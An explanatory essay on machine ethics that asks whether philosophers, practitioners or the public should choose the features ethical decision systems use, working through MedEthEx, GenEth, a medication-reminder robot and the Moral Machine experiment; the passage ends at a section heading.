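# Who should specify the ethically relevant features a machine uses: philosophers, practitioners or the public

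## What an ethically relevant feature is and who can supply it

Machine ethics is research that draws on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build machines whose behaviour towards people is morally acceptable. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines. Some apply rules their designers took from a moral theory, others learn from examples, and others combine the two.

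Whichever method the designers choose, the machine works only from a description of a situation. The description includes only what someone arranged to put in it, such as the harm an action might do or whether a patient consented. Philosophers, practitioners such as nurses and carers, and members of the public can all help decide what it includes.

### A resident refuses a tablet

NICE's *Case scenarios for managing medicines in care homes* (2014), a set of worked examples from the body that issues health and care guidance in England, includes a resident who seems increasingly confused and has started to refuse medicines. Staff should ask whether the refusal is a valid and informed decision. If they have no reason to doubt the resident's capacity to decide, they should respect the refusal and tell the prescriber only if the resident agrees. If they do have a reason, they should tell the prescriber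 about their concerns. The doctor finds that a urinary tract infection is causing the confusion. The infection is treatable and the medicines are not critical, so the decision about taking them may be able to wait until the resident can make it.

Suppose a reminder device logs only "dose missed". It makes the same entry for a resident who has weighed up the side effects and decided against the tablet and for one who no longer understands what the tablet is for. The two residents need different responses, but the device has to alert someone in both cases or in neither.

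Real prototypes use richer descriptions than this, but the same gap can remain. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. When the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the dose, the robot can alert a care worker, remind the resident again, or just record the incident. Each option gets separate scores for autonomy and wellbeing. Recording the incident scores +0.5 for autonomy, because Ramanayake and Nallur assume that the resident meant to miss the dose. Alerting the care worker scores −0.7, and each further reminder lowers the autonomy score by another 0.1. The wellbeing score depends on the option, how much the medicine matters, and how many doses and reminders have gone by.

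Neither formula contains a term for confusion. If an untreated infection had confused the resident, recording the incident would still score +0.5 for respecting a choice the resident never really made. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the simulation on purpose and do not intend it for real homes. But other systems have a similar gap. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists the features that one system weighs, including minimising harm, respecting autonomy and honouring commitments, but the list omits a person's capacity to decide.

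### Features, scores, verdicts and rules

An ethically relevant feature is a property of a situation or action that counts for or against doing something, such as whether the resident understands what she is refusing. A case is a description of a real or hypothetical situation and the actions open to the agent. A feature score is the number or category that records how far a feature is present in a case. A verdict is a judge's answer about which action in a case is right, or how acceptable an action is. The decision rule, including any weights it uses, turns feature scores into a choice. Designers can write the rule or have the machine learn it from verdicts.

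These definitions lead to a simple limit. Write *x* for a case, φ(*x*) for its list of feature scores and *f* for the decision rule, so that the machine's answer is *f*(φ(*x*)). Suppose that two cases have identical scores:

φ(*x*₁) = φ(*x*₂), and therefore *f*(φ(*x*₁)) = *f*(φ(*x*₂)).

This holds for every possible *f*. If the right verdicts on the two cases differ, the machine gets at least one of them wrong. A larger neural network widens the choice of *f*, and more training examples help to pick a better *f*, but neither changes φ, so neither can make up for a missing feature.

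It is also possible to say how much a missing feature costs. Imagine 100 missed doses with the same scores, of which 70 are considered refusals and 30 come from confusion. The best available rule treats all 100 as considered refusals and makes 30 mistakes. In general, no rule can have an error rate below the average, over all cases, of

1 − max*ᵥ* P(*v* | φ(*x*)),

where P(*v* | φ(*x*)) is the share of cases with those scores for which *v* is the right verdict. A new feature that separates the 70 from the 30 would bring this floor down to zero. It would also need someone to score it reliably, and every added feature tends to increase the number of examples that a machine needs to learn from.

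Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, a program that builds ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists, treat opposite verdicts on identically scored cases as a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the contradiction shows that either a feature is missing or the scale for an existing feature is too narrow.

The problem also arises for machines that learn directly from sensor data or text. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that an agent trained by rewards derives its behaviour from what it can observe, so its designer has to make sure that those observations are sufficient for ethical behaviour. For example, a camera can record that a resident left a pill untouched, but not the reason.

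### Five jobs that are easy to run together

When developers report that they "consulted experts", the experts could have done any of five jobs: writing the cases, naming the features, scoring the features in each case, giving the verdicts, or judging how well the finished system behaves. One group can do all five, but often several groups share them. The table shows who did each job for the medication robot and for a study of language models, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025).

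| Job | Medication robot (Ramanayake and Nallur) | Second experiment on language models (Kilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cases | The authors, who varied a published dilemma | The authors, who had a language model rewrite 30 existing narratives; a moral philosopher chose 12 |
| Naming the features | The authors | The respondents: philosophers, lay people and six language models |
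| Scoring the features | The authors' formulas | Nobody separately; the respondents gave each feature a weight |
| Giving the verdicts | One elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience | The same respondents |
| Judging the result | Two ethicists, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 586 online participants, who compared answers in pairs |

The medication robot draws on a practitioner's expertise, but the practitioner supplied verdicts rather than features. For each case, the robot's knowledge base stores how acceptable the practitioner found an action and which value, such as wellbeing, lay behind that opinion. If the practitioner had wanted to know whether the resident seemed muddled that morning, the stored verdict would not have recorded it. The robot's features are therefore author-specified, meaning that the people who built the system or designed the study chose them. A practitioner-derived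 feature comes from practitioners' own accounts or decisions, not just from their scoring or judging cases in terms that somebody else picked.

The jobs also overlap because whoever writes a case has usually done some of the naming already. Kilov and colleagues point out that a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends on a forced choice. Almost every remaining detail matters, so the reader hardly has to look for the relevant ones. Their two experiments suggest that this affects how well models perform against lay people. On typical published cases, online raters judged four of six language models better than lay people at identifying the morally relevant features. On new cases with irrelevant detail mixed in, no model did better than lay people and three did significantly worse. The models date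 from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the point about how people write cases does not depend on them.

The order of the tasks can vary too. On their website, Machine Ethics, the Andersons start with cases on which people already agree and then work out the features. For the medication robot, autonomy and wellbeing were chosen as the features before the practitioner's opinions could have any effect.

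### Three candidate sources

Ethicists, meaning people trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics, have practice in drawing distinctions and can say whether two cases really differ and in what respect. Anderson and Anderson argue that ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases. When ethicists disagree, it should be possible to tell whether they see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh the features differently.

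There is some evidence, though not decisive, against giving ethicists a special role. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did not significantly outperform lay people at naming features or on any other measure.

The raters were lay people, so the result concerns what lay people find convincing. The researchers also picked the best answer from each group for every case, which would tend to narrow any gap between the groups.

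Practitioners, who make these decisions at work, see real cases. They know reasons for refusing medicine that have little to do with autonomy as philosophers discuss it. According to NICE, a tablet may be hard to swallow, taste unpleasant or arrive at the wrong time of day. NICE also recommends that staff record anything that may hinder informed consent, including poor hearing or eyesight and difficulty understanding English. PrescQIPP, which publishes prescribing guidance for the NHS, suggests finding out why a resident refused and, depending on the reasons, coming back after a short interval. These cues have all been written down, but experienced carers may rely on others that they cannot put into words. However, experience also teaches practitioners the habits of their workplace, good and bad.

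The public has standing because its members will live with the machine. They may also raise concerns that the designers left out. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) lists privacy, dignity and perceived surveillance among older adults' main concerns about such technology, and the medication robot has no score for any of them. But crowd ratings, the verdicts researchers collect from many members of the public or paid online workers, do not necessarily come from the people affected. Of the 586 raters in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, only eight were 75 or older. Having so few older raters would matter a great deal for a care-home robot, though it hardly matters for the everyday interpersonal dilemmas in that study.

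These sources can complement each other. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss a care robot whose patient asks for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for autonomy favours pouring it, and the duty to prevent harm may count against it. An ethicist can supply both considerations, but the patient's doctor is needed to add that heavy drinking would be a sign of depression in this patient or conflict dangerously with their medication.

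### Predicting a verdict and being right

A machine can correctly predict what a group of people would say about a case even when the group is wrong. Kilov and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the same objection to tests built from moral dilemmas, because these tests measure how well a machine agrees with some set of humans on average.

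Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish a descriptive task from a normative one. For a moral question *q* and a population π, the descriptive task is to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgements *j* that the population would give. The normative task is to produce a judgement with a justification that follows validly from a moral theory *T* applied to the morally relevant features of *q*. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, since a model may match the population without producing a valid justification, or reason validly from a theory that the population rejects.

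A machine that succeeds at the normative task could still be wrong, because *T* could be mistaken. The task also takes the relevant features as given. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this as a separate gap. They find no general method for identifying relevant features, and existing tests cover only the features their designers anticipated.

A property can predict verdicts without being ethically relevant. Suppose that tired carers give up on reluctant residents more often at the end of a shift. Adding the time of day would then help a machine predict carers' verdicts and raise its measured accuracy, but a carer's tiredness is no reason to leave a confused resident untreated.

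### Three kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is how well a rule learned from some cases gives right verdicts when applied to cases, places or judges outside its training. Success with one of these does not imply success with the others.

The least demanding test uses new cases in the same domain. A robot that learned from refusals of painkillers and blood pressure tablets might meet a resident who refuses insulin. The features stay the same, but their scores are at levels or in combinations that the training cases did not include.

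Moving to a new site or domain is harder, since the relevant features may change. Ramanayake and Nallur cite evidence that people's expectations of machines vary between regions, and even within one region. Nallur adds that people expect different ethical behaviour from autonomous vehicles than from healthcare robots. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Conitzer and colleagues saw a generalisable representation of moral dilemmas as the main challenge for machine learning in this area, and suggested building one from broad concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. A broad feature such as "harm" applies almost anywhere but may give many different cases the same score. "The tablet is hard to swallow" distinguishes cases that a carer needs to tell apart, but it is useless for a self-driving car.

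The remaining test is to compare the rule with the verdicts of new judges. A rule that reproduces one carer's verdicts may not match those of other carers, ethicists or residents. Even judges from a single pool can differ widely. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. With about eight raters per comparison, random choices would produce a figure of roughly 64 per cent. Agreement was therefore above chance, but weak enough that a different panel could well pick a different winner.

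## How GenEth takes its features from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed GenEth so that ethicists could largely specify a machine's ethics. An ethicist describes a case to the program, names the features that matter in it, scores them and says which action is right. The program checks these answers for contradictions and works out a decision rule. The main account of GenEth dates from 2014. Anderson and Anderson published a fuller one in 2018, which describes the same dialogue with ethicists and the same kind of test.

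### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

GenEth grew out of an earlier program, MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one type of dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The medication robot described earlier faces a similar choice.

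In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain where the features came from. Their first program, Jeremy, was utilitarian. It multiplied a rough estimate of the pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from −2 to 2, by its likelihood, and added up the results. The team abandoned this approach because this kind of utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. They preferred the view of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and the team wanted a machine to learn this from examples.

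For medicine, they used the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), justice and respect for autonomy. MedEthEx leaves out justice and scores the other three. It is still difficult to choose a starting theory for this kind of program, and Meier, Hein and colleagues explain why in their paper on METHAD, a later medical ethics adviser from the Technical University of Munich.

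The verdicts also came from philosophers. The team drew on the intuitions of the project's own ethicist and of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose *Deciding for Others* (1989) is about making decisions on behalf of patients. Health workers were involved only as users, because the team expected them to have the information needed to score a case.

The training set had four cases. Each number in the table is the right action's score minus the other action's score.

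| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
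| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, out of what his doctor believes is depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these, MedEthEx learned that the professional should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some avoidable harm or give up a large benefit. Otherwise the professional should accept the decision.

No set of weights could have produced this rule. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*c* > 4(*a* + *b*), and the chemotherapy case requires *a* + *b* > *c*. Together they imply 3*c* > 4*c*, which is impossible for a positive *c*. Weights fail because full autonomy works as a threshold. Once a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, even the prospect of his death does not justify further pressure. Anderson and colleagues therefore used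 inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples.

The paper counts 18 possible cases of this dilemma, based on three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and whether the decision is fully autonomous. Four examples were enough for a rule that covers all 18. But the other cases are only new combinations of scores that the designers had already defined, so this is the least demanding kind of generalisation.

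Much of the assessment goes into the autonomy score. Accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 if the nurse or doctor believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. Philosophers drew up the list of things the nurse or doctor has to look for in deciding this: whether the patient understands his condition, whether other people or a lack of money are putting pressure on him, and whether pain, medication or irrational fear is affecting his judgement.

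### Turning cases into numbers

MedEthEx started with fixed duties and scales. In a 2013 paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that this biased the learning towards those duties and scales. GenEth starts with no features and acquires them from the ethicist, case by case.

GenEth stores each feature of an action as a whole number, which is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. For each feature, the program infers a duty to maximise it (as with respect for autonomy) or minimise it (as with harm). It then represents each action as a list of numbers that record how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. A case compares two actions. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's gives a positive case, and reversing the subtraction gives a negative case, which the finished rule must reject.

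Write Δ*dᵢ* for the difference between actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ on duty *i*. The principle says that *a*₁ is preferable to *a*₂ if at least one clause *j* is true, where each clause sets a minimum for every difference:

Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁*ⱼ* and Δ*d*₂ ≥ *v*₂*ⱼ* and … and Δ*dₙ* ≥ *vₙⱼ*.

The main worked example in Anderson and Anderson is a car that can take control from its driver or leave the driver in charge. The driver may be speeding, out of lane or about to hit something. Five features matter: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The table gives the positive cases, with the differences for each feature in that order.

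| Case | Situation | Right action | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | A hay bale is ahead, another vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
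| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | A person is ahead and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

### Learning from the first two cases

Only the first three features are in use when the ethicist enters Case 1. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1), and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1). Both actions avoid the object and leave the lane, but only the second respects the driver's choice. The positive case is therefore (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2).

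Every score so far is either −1 or 1, so a difference can be anything from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the most permissive clause it can write, with minimums of (−2, −2, −2). This accepts the positive case and the negative case alike. The program then raises the minimums step by step until the clause rejects the negative case. Raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 is enough. The principle after Case 1 is simply

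Δautonomy ≥ −1.

The existing rule fails on Case 2, in which the driver is weaving for no reason and the right action is to take control. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The rule rejects the positive case, because −2 is below its minimum for autonomy, and accepts the negative one.

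GenEth therefore starts again from (−2, −2, −2) with both cases. Raising the minimums for lane and autonomy to −1 gets rid of both negative cases, but it also loses the positive case for the weaving driver. The program keeps this clause, which still covers Case 1, and opens a second one for the case it has lost. In the second clause it raises the minimum for staying in lane to 1. That covers (0, 2, −2) and rejects both (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). The principle is now

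(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

In ordinary language, the car should respect the driver's choice unless doing so would make it keep to its lane much less well.

GenEth sets the minimums as low as the cases allow, so that the principle also gives answers about new cases. These answers are provisional, as Anderson and Anderson say, because a minimum of −1 also accepts a tie, in which neither action does better. The program raises the minimum to 1 only after it is given a tie as a negative example.

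After all six cases the principle has five clauses. An action is preferable if it does better by at least 1 on staying in lane, on preventing a collision or on preventing harm. It is also preferable if it does better by at least 1 on the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on harm, or if it is no more than 1 worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm. The principle fits every training case, but it can rank each of two actions above the other. If a driver steers out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back, taking control is preferable under one clause because it does better on staying in lane. Leaving the driver in charge is preferable under another clause because it does better on preventing harm.

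GenEth has all the features needed to settle this. It lacks only a training case in which they conflict, which an ethicist could supply in a minute. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would do and that more cases would refine the principle. A missing feature is a harder problem because no choice of minimums can make up for it.

### How a contradiction exposes a missing feature

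Suppose an ethicist has so far given GenEth only two features for cases about speeding drivers, respect for autonomy and keeping within the speed limit. She enters a case in which the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, and says the car should leave him in control. Leaving him in control scores (1, −1) on the two features, and taking control scores (−1, 1). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the positive case, (2, −2).

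She then enters a case in which a driver is mildly over the limit for no special reason, and says that the car should take control. Each action has the same scores as before, but this time the other action is right, so the positive case is (−2, 2) and the negative case is (2, −2). GenEth now has to accept (2, −2) because of the hospital case and reject it because of the mild speeding case.

The verdict on mild speeding is an assumption for this example. Anderson and Anderson use the situation as a test question but publish no scores for it, and people could reasonably disagree about the answer. Accidents often stem from low-stakes choices, according to the philosopher Veljko Dubljević, who gives driving five miles over the limit as an example (NC State, 2025). His team wants to use data on such choices to train autonomous vehicles, and it tested its experiments on philosophers because it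 couldn't think of a more critical audience.

When GenEth finds a contradiction, the ethicist can change one of her verdicts, add a feature, or widen the scale of an existing feature. Here, adding prevention of harm resolves it. Leaving the driver in charge scores 2 higher on this feature if a passenger needs a hospital, and makes no difference to it if nobody does. The positive case, with the hospital trip, becomes (2, −2, 2), and the negative case, with the mild speeder, becomes (2, −2, 0). A clause that requires a difference of at least 1 on prevention of harm covers the first case but not the second.

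Widening the scale can remove a contradiction without identifying the reason for it. In Case 5, the driver who is far over the limit scores 2 and −2 on speed, where the hospital driver scores 1 and −1. On autonomy and speed alone, the negative case is then (2, −4), which no longer contradicts (2, −2). But a driver who is far over the limit on the way to hospital would also score (2, −4), and the contradiction would return. The two drivers differ because of the passenger, which a finer speed scale cannot record.

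Even when a feature is the right one, the machine must be able to score it reliably. In Case 3, the evidence for an emergency is that the car's satellite navigation is set for a hospital, but a nurse late for her shift would have the same destination. Without further evidence, such as a call to the emergency services, the car would treat the two journeys alike.

Anderson and Anderson give a real dialogue for the medication-reminding dilemma, where a machine must decide whether to notify an overseer that a patient has not taken a medicine. The ethicist begins with a patient who will come to harm without the medicine and says the machine should notify, so the program records harm as a feature. In the ethicist's next case, the medicine has only a small benefit and the patient does not want it. The ethicist says the machine should not notify, even though notifying scores better on benefit. GenEth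 requires the preferable action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy.

A medicine with a considerable benefit then produces a contradiction, because it has the same scores as the medicine with a small benefit but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolves this by widening the scale for benefit from 1 to 2. The last patient refuses to respond. His medicine would bring only a small benefit, so his scores match those of the patient who declined, but somebody ought to know that he is not responding. The ethicist resolves this contradiction by adding a new feature, interaction.

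The method works as intended here. GenEth can detect that two cases have the same scores and opposite verdicts, but it cannot work out that the difference lies in the patient's silence. It prompts the ethicist for cases that might be revealing, such as ones in which the opposite action would be right, but the ethicist has to think of them.

The system would still miss the resident with the urinary tract infection from the earlier example. She answers the reminder and says no, so interaction is present, and her refusal gets the same autonomy score as a considered one. MedEthEx could have told the two refusals apart, because its autonomy scale distinguished fully autonomous decisions from less autonomous ones. Anderson and Anderson narrowed that scale to −1 and +1 for medication reminders because they judged that the new dilemma did not need as wide a range. An ethicist could widen it again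 after entering a case with a confused patient, but someone who gives out medicines every day seems more likely to think of that case.

A robot that follows such a principle also depends on the information people give it. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer enters the time for a medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur and for the good to be lost. The robot uses these numbers to calculate how its duties change over time. None of the inputs concerns the patient's state of mind that day.

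### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the system's answers to questions about dilemmas with ethicists' answers. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions across four areas: medication reminders, whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, including the project's own, and they agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent.

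Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the training cases. A learned principle must fit its training cases by construction, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but not whether the principle extends to new cases. Agreement on the other 11 questions matters most, because the method is meant to produce principles for untested cases, but the paper does not report it separately. If all 17 disagreements between the ethicists and the system fell on these new questions, the ethicists agreed with the system on 38 of 55 answers there, or 69 per cent. If none did, the figure is 100 per cent.

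The count should also exclude the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Anderson and Anderson find this agreement reassuring for the new cases, and it is some evidence that the principle captured one person's views. The other four ethicists agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent, which is still well above what guessing between two actions would produce. However, the test had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether nurses, drivers or members of the public would have agreed with the system less often.

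The test also could not easily reveal a missing feature. Someone must turn each question into scores before the principle can be applied to it, and the scores cover only the features the project has already named. An ethicist who reads the question in words may think of others.

This makes one of the paper's proposals questionable. Anderson and Anderson believe that they could improve the result by rewording the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". One of the new questions reads in full, "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit." An ethicist might reasonably wonder whether the road is empty, whether children are nearby or whether everyone else is driving at the same speed. A reworded question could say that nobody is at risk and that the only issues are the limit and the driver's autonomy. Agreement would probably rise, partly for the legitimate reason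 that everyone would have the same situation in mind. But the ethicists would also learn from the question which features to consider. The test would then measure how they weigh the project's features, without giving them a chance to object to the list.

In GenEth's own procedure, conflicting verdicts are a sign that a feature may be missing. Applying that procedure to the test's 17 disagreements, by asking each dissenting ethicist for a reason and entering any new feature that came up, would have made them more useful.

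In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that this form of evaluation is insufficient for judging an autonomous system's behaviour. They consider verification a better standard, in which designers make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions. GenEth does rather well by that standard, because a user can trace an action to a clause of the principle, and the clause to the cases that produced it. But this kind of verification only checks whether a machine follows its principle. If the principle has no term for confusion, the machine can follow it perfectly and still leave the confused resident alone.

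### The argument for relying on ethicists

Anderson and Anderson base their argument on the agreement they see among ethicists about many particular cases. They accept that some questions remain disputed, but expect agreement to be common in the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, because they think how machines should treat people is less controversial than how people should treat each other. In their view, machines should not make decisions where ethicists have not reached a consensus.

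That last condition is an attractive safeguard because it means a program does not have to settle moral controversies and a developer cannot simply pick the ethicist whose answers are most convenient. It also fits how GenEth learns, since a contradiction is informative only if both verdicts are correct.

But the safeguard depends on what counts as a consensus. In the Ethical Turing Test, all five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions. On the other 11, a majority agreed with it and at least one disagreed. Anderson and Anderson count these majorities as consensus, so they find a consensus on all 28 questions. If consensus meant unanimity, the machine would have to leave 39 per cent of the questions to people. The method has no rule for how much agreement is enough, and five ethicists, one of them from the project, are too few to settle that with any confidence.

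Ethicists disagreed most about the treatment dilemma that MedEthEx had dealt with. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than ethicists in other applied fields. By 2014, Anderson and Anderson were suggesting that machines were unlikely to handle this dilemma because it was so sensitive, and that consensus was clearer in the other three areas. This may well be right, but it narrows the claim, because ethicists' agreement is most dependable for milder decisions, where their training adds least to ordinary good sense.

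Another reason to use ethicists is that GenEth needs someone who can look at two cases with identical scores and say what distinguishes them. This reason holds even if ethicists' verdicts are no better than other people's. Philosophers routinely construct pairs of cases that differ in one respect and name the difference. The dialogue about the silent patient is a small example of this skill. But Kilov and colleagues found that philosophers did not significantly outperform lay people at naming features, so the skill may not carry over to realistic cases full of irrelevant detail.

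### How stable are philosophers' judgements?

If ethicists' verdicts are to serve as training data, they should depend on what is in the case. The order in which someone reads two cases is not an ethically relevant feature of either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether that order affects philosophers' verdicts.

An online experiment tested 324 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, 753 with one in another subject and 1,389 with none. Participants judged hypothetical scenarios, including trolley cases, in which saving several people means killing one. The scenarios came in related sets that drew on three distinctions: harm as a means or as a side effect, acting or failing to act, and good or bad luck. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios, which affected the judgements of all three groups to a similar extent. The order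 also affected how likely philosophers were to endorse the general principles behind the scenarios.

The effect on principles is more awkward for GenEth than a change in a philosopher's opinion of a difficult case. The Andersons' method derives a general principle from verdicts on cases, and these philosophers seem to have done something similar with verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced.

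In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that giving philosophers time to think did not reduce the effects of order or framing on their judgments, so answering too quickly does not seem to explain those effects. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. To test framing, they asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease and described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested were no less susceptible than the others.

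Both experiments recruited philosophers in general, many of whom do not specialise in ethics. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, 2022) compared expert ethicists with lay people on five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected even the ethicists, though in some cases they did slightly better than the lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that these results are not enough to support the usual defence of philosophers' intuitions, which assumes that irrelevant factors are unlikely to sway experts.

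Regina Rini (2015), in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise*, objects to the use of familiar cases in this research. A philosopher who reads a trolley case has probably seen it many times, along with the arguments about it, while a lay person is seeing it for the first time. They are doing different tasks, so similar results need not mean similar ability. The objection has some force against the comparison, but it helps GenEth less, because GenEth needs verdicts that don't change with the order of the cases, and philosophers' familiarity with the cases did not produce such verdicts.

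A better reply for the Andersons is that these experiments used cases on which people are known to disagree, while GenEth is supposed to learn only from cases on which ethicists agree. A philosopher who wavers over a trolley case may still judge consistently whether a car should brake for a pedestrian. The order effects therefore do not show that GenEth's training verdicts are unreliable, but they do show that a single ethicist's confidence is a poor test of whether ethicists agree on a case.

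Order effects also complicate the use of contradictions. Suppose an ethicist considers the mild speeder straight after several near-collisions and says the car should take control. She might have left the driver alone if that case had come first. GenEth would report a contradiction with the hospital case and prompt her to resolve it. She could change her verdict, but a trained philosopher can usually find some difference between two cases, so she might instead add a feature to account for what was really an effect of the order. A simple precaution would be to give the cases to several ethicists separately, in different orders, and to treat a contradiction as evidence of a missing feature only if the opposing verdicts persist. GenEth already prompts its user to revisit earlier cases when a contradiction arises, which would catch some of these errors.

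This weakens the argument for consulting ethicists alone, but it doesn't make lay people a better source of verdicts, since the same biases affected them at least as much. The Andersons' project has since expanded in scope, and Machine Ethics lists work from 2020 onwards on incorporating public opinion in policy decisions.

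## How the Moral Machine put researchers' features to the public

GenEth takes both its features and its verdicts from ethicists. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, collected verdicts from millions of members of the public. Visitors decided how a self-driving car with failed brakes should crash, but researchers had already chosen the features that distinguished one crash from another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the visitors' decisions.

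### From the trolley problem to a website

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where he will kill five people or steer onto one where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer. Foot compared this case with one in which a judge could have an innocent man executed to prevent a riot that would kill several people. Few people think the judge may do this, even though fewer people would die, so something besides the number of deaths must matter. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, such as one in which a bystander could stop the trolley by pushing someone off a bridge.

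Philosophers use pairs of cases like these to find features. They try to work out why the verdicts differ, much as an ethicist does when GenEth reports a contradiction. The Moral Machine's designers instead chose the features first and used the verdicts to measure how much each one counted.

Awad and colleagues had a practical reason for asking the public. Any agreement ethicists reached on how a car should crash would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. This is a good argument for finding out what people will accept, but it doesn't show that the public's verdicts are right or that researchers can list the relevant features without help.

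### What visitors could choose between

In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group of characters or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types that include a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The table lists the nine attributes the researchers varied and the preferences they found.

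| Attribute | Options | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans or pets | Humans, strongly |
| Number | More or fewer characters | More, strongly |
| Age | Younger or older | Younger, strongly |
| Law | Crossing legally or illegally | Legally, moderately |
| Social status | Higher or lower | Higher, less strongly |
| Fitness | Fit or large | Fit, less strongly |
| Gender | Women or men | Women, less strongly |
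| Relation to the car | Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, weakly |
| Intervention | Staying on course or swerving | Staying on course, weakly |

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested species, number, age, status, fitness and gender, with two dilemmas for each, and the last was completely random. The program also varied the other three attributes at random in every dilemma. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

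### Estimating the effect of one attribute

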